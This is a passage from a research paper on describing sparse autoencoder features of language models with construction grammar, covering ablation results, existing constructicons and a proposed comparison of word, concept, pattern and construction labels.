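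A list of favoured words may still be a poor description of the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the effects. In each context, they ran the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and then on $\hat{x} - f_j d_j$, which is the same reconstruction without feature $j$. Comparing these two keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result. If $v_i$ is the change in the next-token scores in context $i$, scaled to length 1, the agreement across $n$ contexts is

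$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

$C$ is 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same direction. But suppose a feature helps a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it lowers the score of *apple* in one prompt and of *car* in another. If no other scores change, the two directions are perpendicular and $C$ is 0, even though the feature helped the model copy a word both times.

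Hoang and colleagues compared features connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, with features active in tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying. The table adds up their results for three SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. A feature active in several prompt tasks counts more than once.

| Effects of removing the feature | Facts | Prompt tasks |
|---|---|---|
| one consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
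| a few directions | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| other simple patterns | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| spread over many directions | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| no category fitted | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |
| total | 10,632 | 239 |

They conclude that the effects of fact features have more structure. That is true of the 19% whose effects covered a few directions, but most features in both groups fitted no category. The clearer result is that hardly any feature of either type had one consistent effect.

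We should expect the same of a *let alone* feature. Removing it might make "easier" less probable in a sentence about rocks and "farther" less probable in one about cities. The output field therefore has to allow a rule, such as "makes the first statement the stronger one", as well as a list of words. Because a vague rule could fit any effect, researchers should count a rule as correct only if it predicts the feature's effects in new sentences.

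### Slots, links and degrees

Boggust and colleagues give the pattern `[:field musician:]` for a feature that activates on the names of famous musicians, such as "Taylor Swift". A reader could wrongly infer from the pattern that "guitarist" would activate it too. An inventory entry could prevent this mistake by marking which positions are fixed and which are open, and by listing both fillers that activate the feature and fillers that don't. The entry should also be able to group features for different fillers of the same slot, such as *actor* and *chef* as subjects.

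The inventory would need to link general features to specific ones, such as a feature for the double-object pattern to one for *give someone a call*. Researchers would then know where to check for absorption before rejecting the general feature's label.

Degrees of membership matter because a label based on the strongest examples can fail on weaker ones, as happened with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. An entry should include examples from the whole range of activation, along with people's judgements of how typical each sentence is. It has to record activation and typicality in separate fields so that researchers can test whether they agree.

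### Features with no linguistic form

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to pictures of the bridge, and other features respond to errors in code. Requiring every entry in the inventory to have a linguistic form would lead annotators to invent forms for features like these.

Some features don't have a fixed topic. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt contains random words such as "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged". When the first five words appear again later, the model has to answer "enlarged". In one of the SAEs, five features were active on at least 90% of such prompts. Four of the five were equally reliable in another task, in which the prompt pairs trigger words with arbitrary labels. English has no convention that gives the repetition a meaning, though one could call it a form with open slots. "Copying" is a better label, but an incomplete one, because the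 researchers selected features that were active on these prompts without requiring them to be inactive elsewhere.

### Labels that others can reproduce and test

Two annotators can describe the same feature correctly in different words. Even semantic regexes, which are more consistent than prose, allow both `[:symbol German:]` and `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` for what may be one pattern. Boggust and colleagues suggest something like programmers' style guides. In *Constructional Syntax*, Boas (2025) proposes a systematic way to identify and describe constructions in a corpus. People who label features could use a written procedure too.

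To measure how well two labels agree, it is better to compare the predictions they lead to than their wording. But if two unrelated labels each lead a reader to expect activity in 5% of ordinary sentences, the predictions will agree on about 90% of sentences by chance. A fair comparison therefore needs roughly equal numbers of active and inactive sentences, including near misses.

Finally, a label can be reproducible and still describe something the model doesn't use, so each entry needs a causal check. Hoang and colleagues removed nine features connected with the trigger-word task, and the model's accuracy on prompts it had previously answered correctly fell to 18.4%. Removing nine randomly chosen features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. For the copying task in a different SAE, the figures were 95.7% and 98.3%, a much smaller difference. Without the random comparison,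 a researcher couldn't tell how much of either drop came from general damage to the model. Removing features as a group doesn't show that each one matters.

### What existing constructicons offer

Linguists who compile constructicons have already dealt with several of these problems. The Berkeley FrameNet Constructicon grew out of FrameNet, a database that describes English words through frames, which are typical situations with roles. *Construction Annotation Workshop* (Ellsworth, 2017) shows how the Constructicon marks "she felt her way forward". *Felt* and *her way* are inside the construction, while *she* and *forward* are parts of the surrounding sentence that fill its roles. The same division would help in describing *let alone*, because the negative it needs can be several words away. According to *Relations between frames and constructions* (2018), this kind of annotation covers both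 form and meaning, inside the construction and outside it.

The existing inventory of constructions is too small to cover a model's features. Perek and Patten counted 73 entries in September 2018, some of them incomplete, whereas one small SAE dictionary has 16,000 features. Even if every feature were a construction, nearly all would have no matching entry.

Annotated text offers better coverage. Universal Dependencies is a collection of grammatically annotated texts in more than 140 languages. *UCxn* (Weissweiler, Böbel and colleagues, 2024) adds construction labels to it, covering five families of constructions in ten languages. In "You have a pencil?", the word *have* carries the label `Interrogative-Polar-Direct`, whose parts run from general to specific. Researchers could run a model on these texts and check whether a feature is active where a label appears, though it might be active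 on another word in the construction.

The labels come from automatic searches of grammatical structure, so they are least reliable where only meaning separates two constructions. "I hammered the metal flat" and "I left the door open" have the same structure, but only the hammering causes the state that follows. Weissweiler and colleagues gave up counting sentences like the first in most of the languages. The search for phrases like "day after day", which have a strict form, worked in almost all of them.

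Fluid Construction Grammar is a formal language for constructions that a computer can use both to interpret and to produce sentences. Each construction has conditions for its use in each direction and information that it adds when those conditions are met. This formalism comes closest to having separate input and output entries, and its entries can be tested because a wrong one can produce a wrong interpretation. But its output is a meaning or a sentence, whereas a feature only shifts the probabilities of what comes next.

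The linguist William Croft's comparative concepts are useful for features shared between languages, because they separate a function from the ways of expressing it. The Research Constructicon's *comparative construction (cxn)* page uses his definition of the construction as one that places two things at different points on a scale, as in "The tree is taller than the house". In the same database, Petrenko's *Comparative Construction* (2026) links an English entry to three concepts, one each for the construction, its meaning and its use of a particle (*than*). A feature active on comparisons in many languages could link to the meaning alone, and one active only on *than* could link to the particle. Petrenko reports that such concepts apply only partially to this constructicon.

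### One entry in detail

*Dimensions of constructional meanings in the German Constructicon* (Ziem and Feldmüller, 2023) describes the German Constructicon's entry for phrases like *Stoßstange an Stoßstange* ("bumper to bumper").

| Requirement | What the entry offers | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| rule for sameness | separate from *Seite an Seite* ("side by side"), whose meaning only overlaps with it | partly |
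| input and output | a form (noun, *an*, same noun) and a function (things close together in an unbroken row) | for speakers, not models |
| slots and fillers | *an* is fixed, and the nouns must be countable | yes |
| general and specific links | one more general "mother" and three "sisters", plus families based on form or meaning | yes |
| degrees | how strongly the slots attract particular nouns | partly |
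| features with no linguistic form | no place for them | no |
| reproducible labels | no field for agreement between annotators | no |
| causal check | no field for one | no |

This is a much richer description than any feature label, but it would benefit from a reproducibility check. Ziem and Feldmüller argue that the idea of an unbroken row distinguishes this construction from its relatives, yet they also describe the mother and all three sisters as expressing continuity. Two annotators could reasonably disagree about which of these phrases should activate a "continuity" feature.

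Measuring how strongly slots attract words also takes too much work to repeat for hundreds of constructions, so Ziem and Feldmüller use BERT to predict it from a limited number of annotated examples. That is sensible for a dictionary, but it would be a problem for testing features, because agreement between a feature and an entry is weaker evidence if the entry relies partly on a language model's predictions.

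The Research Constructicon links constructions to corpus data and experimental results, and an inventory of features could similarly link each feature to the results of causal interventions.

### A sample record for a feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature of Gemma 2 2B whose input and output descriptions differ. It activates on references to political events and milestones, but the words it makes more likely are about units of time. One guess is that it helps the model complete phrases like "election day" or "convention week".

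| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| individual feature | number 5635 in the 16K SAE for the MLP (the part with the neurons) of layer 19 | documented |
| kind, and matches in other SAEs | | empty |
| input | references to political events and milestones | documented |
| output: favoured words | days, weeks, weekends and months | documented |
| output: rule across contexts | | empty |
| slots and fillers | a political event, then a unit of time | guess |
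| general and specific links | | empty |
| typical and doubtful examples | | empty |
| activity on code or other languages | | empty |
| agreement between annotators | | empty |
| causal check | descriptions passed the test with strengthened features, but no near misses or removal | partial |

Six of the eleven fields are empty, although this is one of the better-documented features. The causal check is also weak by itself, because a judge who guessed at random would pick the right text a third of the time.

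The guess about slots is easy to test. If it is right, the feature should be active at "election" in "election day", and removing it should make "day" less probable there but have little effect on "day" after "birth". If the feature is equally active in "The election was close", where no unit of time follows, the second slot is part of the feature's output, not its input.

Some input may still activate a feature whose input field is empty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma features that seemed never to be active and built prompts from their output descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the activations passed between layers, but only 9% of those in the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and one other token, so they don't show what activates these features in ordinary writing.

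### A test of the four kinds of label

Suppose a feature is active in "He can't walk, let alone run". Here are four labels it could have, and what a reader would infer from each about two other sentences and the effect of removing the feature.

| Type | Label | "Let alone, the cat sleeps all day" | "Running is harder than walking" | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word | the words *let* and *alone* when they occur together in any sentence | active | inactive | not stated |
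| concept | one thing being harder, larger or less likely than another, however expressed | inactive | active | weaker comparisons of every kind |
| pattern | `@{:context negated sentence:}([:symbol let alone:][:field contrasting phrase:])` | inactive | inactive | not stated |
| construction | negated statement, then *let alone* and contrasting phrase; first statement is stronger | inactive | inactive | weaker inference after *let alone* |

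The three prose labels have twelve words each, because a longer label can include more information in any vocabulary. For the same reason, the construction label has to spell out the form and function instead of just naming the construction. Researchers would give all four types of label the same token limit, which word labels could use for more words and concept labels for more detail.

Gemma 2 2B would be a practical model to start with, since it has public SAEs. Researchers would first compare *let alone* with *or* to check whether Gemma has learned what *let alone* means. If it hasn't, a label that includes the meaning will fail even if construction labels work well in general.

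The test needs two samples of features. A random sample of 400 would show how often each type of label works best. A second sample, of features that distinguish known constructions from near misses, would show whether construction labels help where they are most likely to. Researchers should report the two separately, because the second favours constructions. If the difference in accuracy between two types of label has a standard deviation of 20 points across features, a sample of 400 gives the mean difference a standard error of $20/\sqrt{400} = 1$ point. A mean difference of about 2 points would then be statistically significant.

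One language model would write all four labels from the same evidence. This evidence would include text that activates the feature at every strength, from weak to strong, and the tokens whose scores change when researchers remove the feature. A second model would repeat the labelling from different examples, to measure how reproducible the labels are. Judges who saw only a label would then make three kinds of prediction.

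**Held-out activations.** Judges would predict how active the feature is in new passages, including passages that activate it weakly.

**Near misses.** People who hadn't seen the labels would write sentences that share the feature's usual words, meaning or grammatical pattern, but not all three. The set needs equal numbers of each kind so that it doesn't favor one type of label. Word labels would inevitably do worse if most near misses used the same words in another sense, as would concept labels if most expressed the same meaning in other words.

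**Interventions.** Judges would see a sentence with two possible continuations and predict which one becomes less probable when researchers remove the feature. They would make a separate prediction for each sentence, because a feature's effect can depend on the context. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test uses open-ended prompts such as "I think", which don't contain the scale that a *let alone* feature would act on.

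As a control, researchers would swap labels between features. If the swapped labels scored almost as well as the originals, the labels would be too general to be useful. Researchers would also run the procedure on a model with random weights to measure how well labels can score when the model has learned no language.

They would then repeat everything on an SAE with a different seed and dictionary size, and on neurons, treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. The four types of label must rank in the same order each time, even if individual features don't recur.

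### What the results would mean

Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference counts, for example five points. The evidence for construction labels would be strongest if they scored higher by that margin on both near misses and interventions, in both SAEs. If they did so only in the second sample, that would mean constructions describe some features well, but not that they describe features well in general.

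If patterns predicted activations and near misses as well as constructions did, and construction labels were no better at predicting the effects of interventions, patterns would be enough to describe the features. The features would then respond to a construction's form without representing its meaning, as most small models do with *let alone*.

Concepts would describe features better than constructions if features were usually active on the same meaning in different words, languages or programs, and if removing a feature weakened that meaning in all of them. Words would be enough if most features were as active in "Let alone, the cat sleeps all day" as in the sentence about walking.

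All four types might score poorly. If removing a feature still had effects that repeated across similar sentences, the feature would be doing something regular that existing labels don't describe. Hewitt and colleagues' new words are meant for such cases. If the effects didn't repeat either, the feature might not be a unit worth naming. If the ranking changed from one SAE to another but was stable across different samples of neurons, that would be evidence for labelling neurons instead.

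Different types of label could also score best for different features. Researchers could then sort features into kinds, but they would need a rule chosen before they saw the scores, such as whether a feature is active in more than one language. Otherwise they could assign each feature to whichever type of label happened to describe it best, and every view would appear to be right about the features assigned to it.
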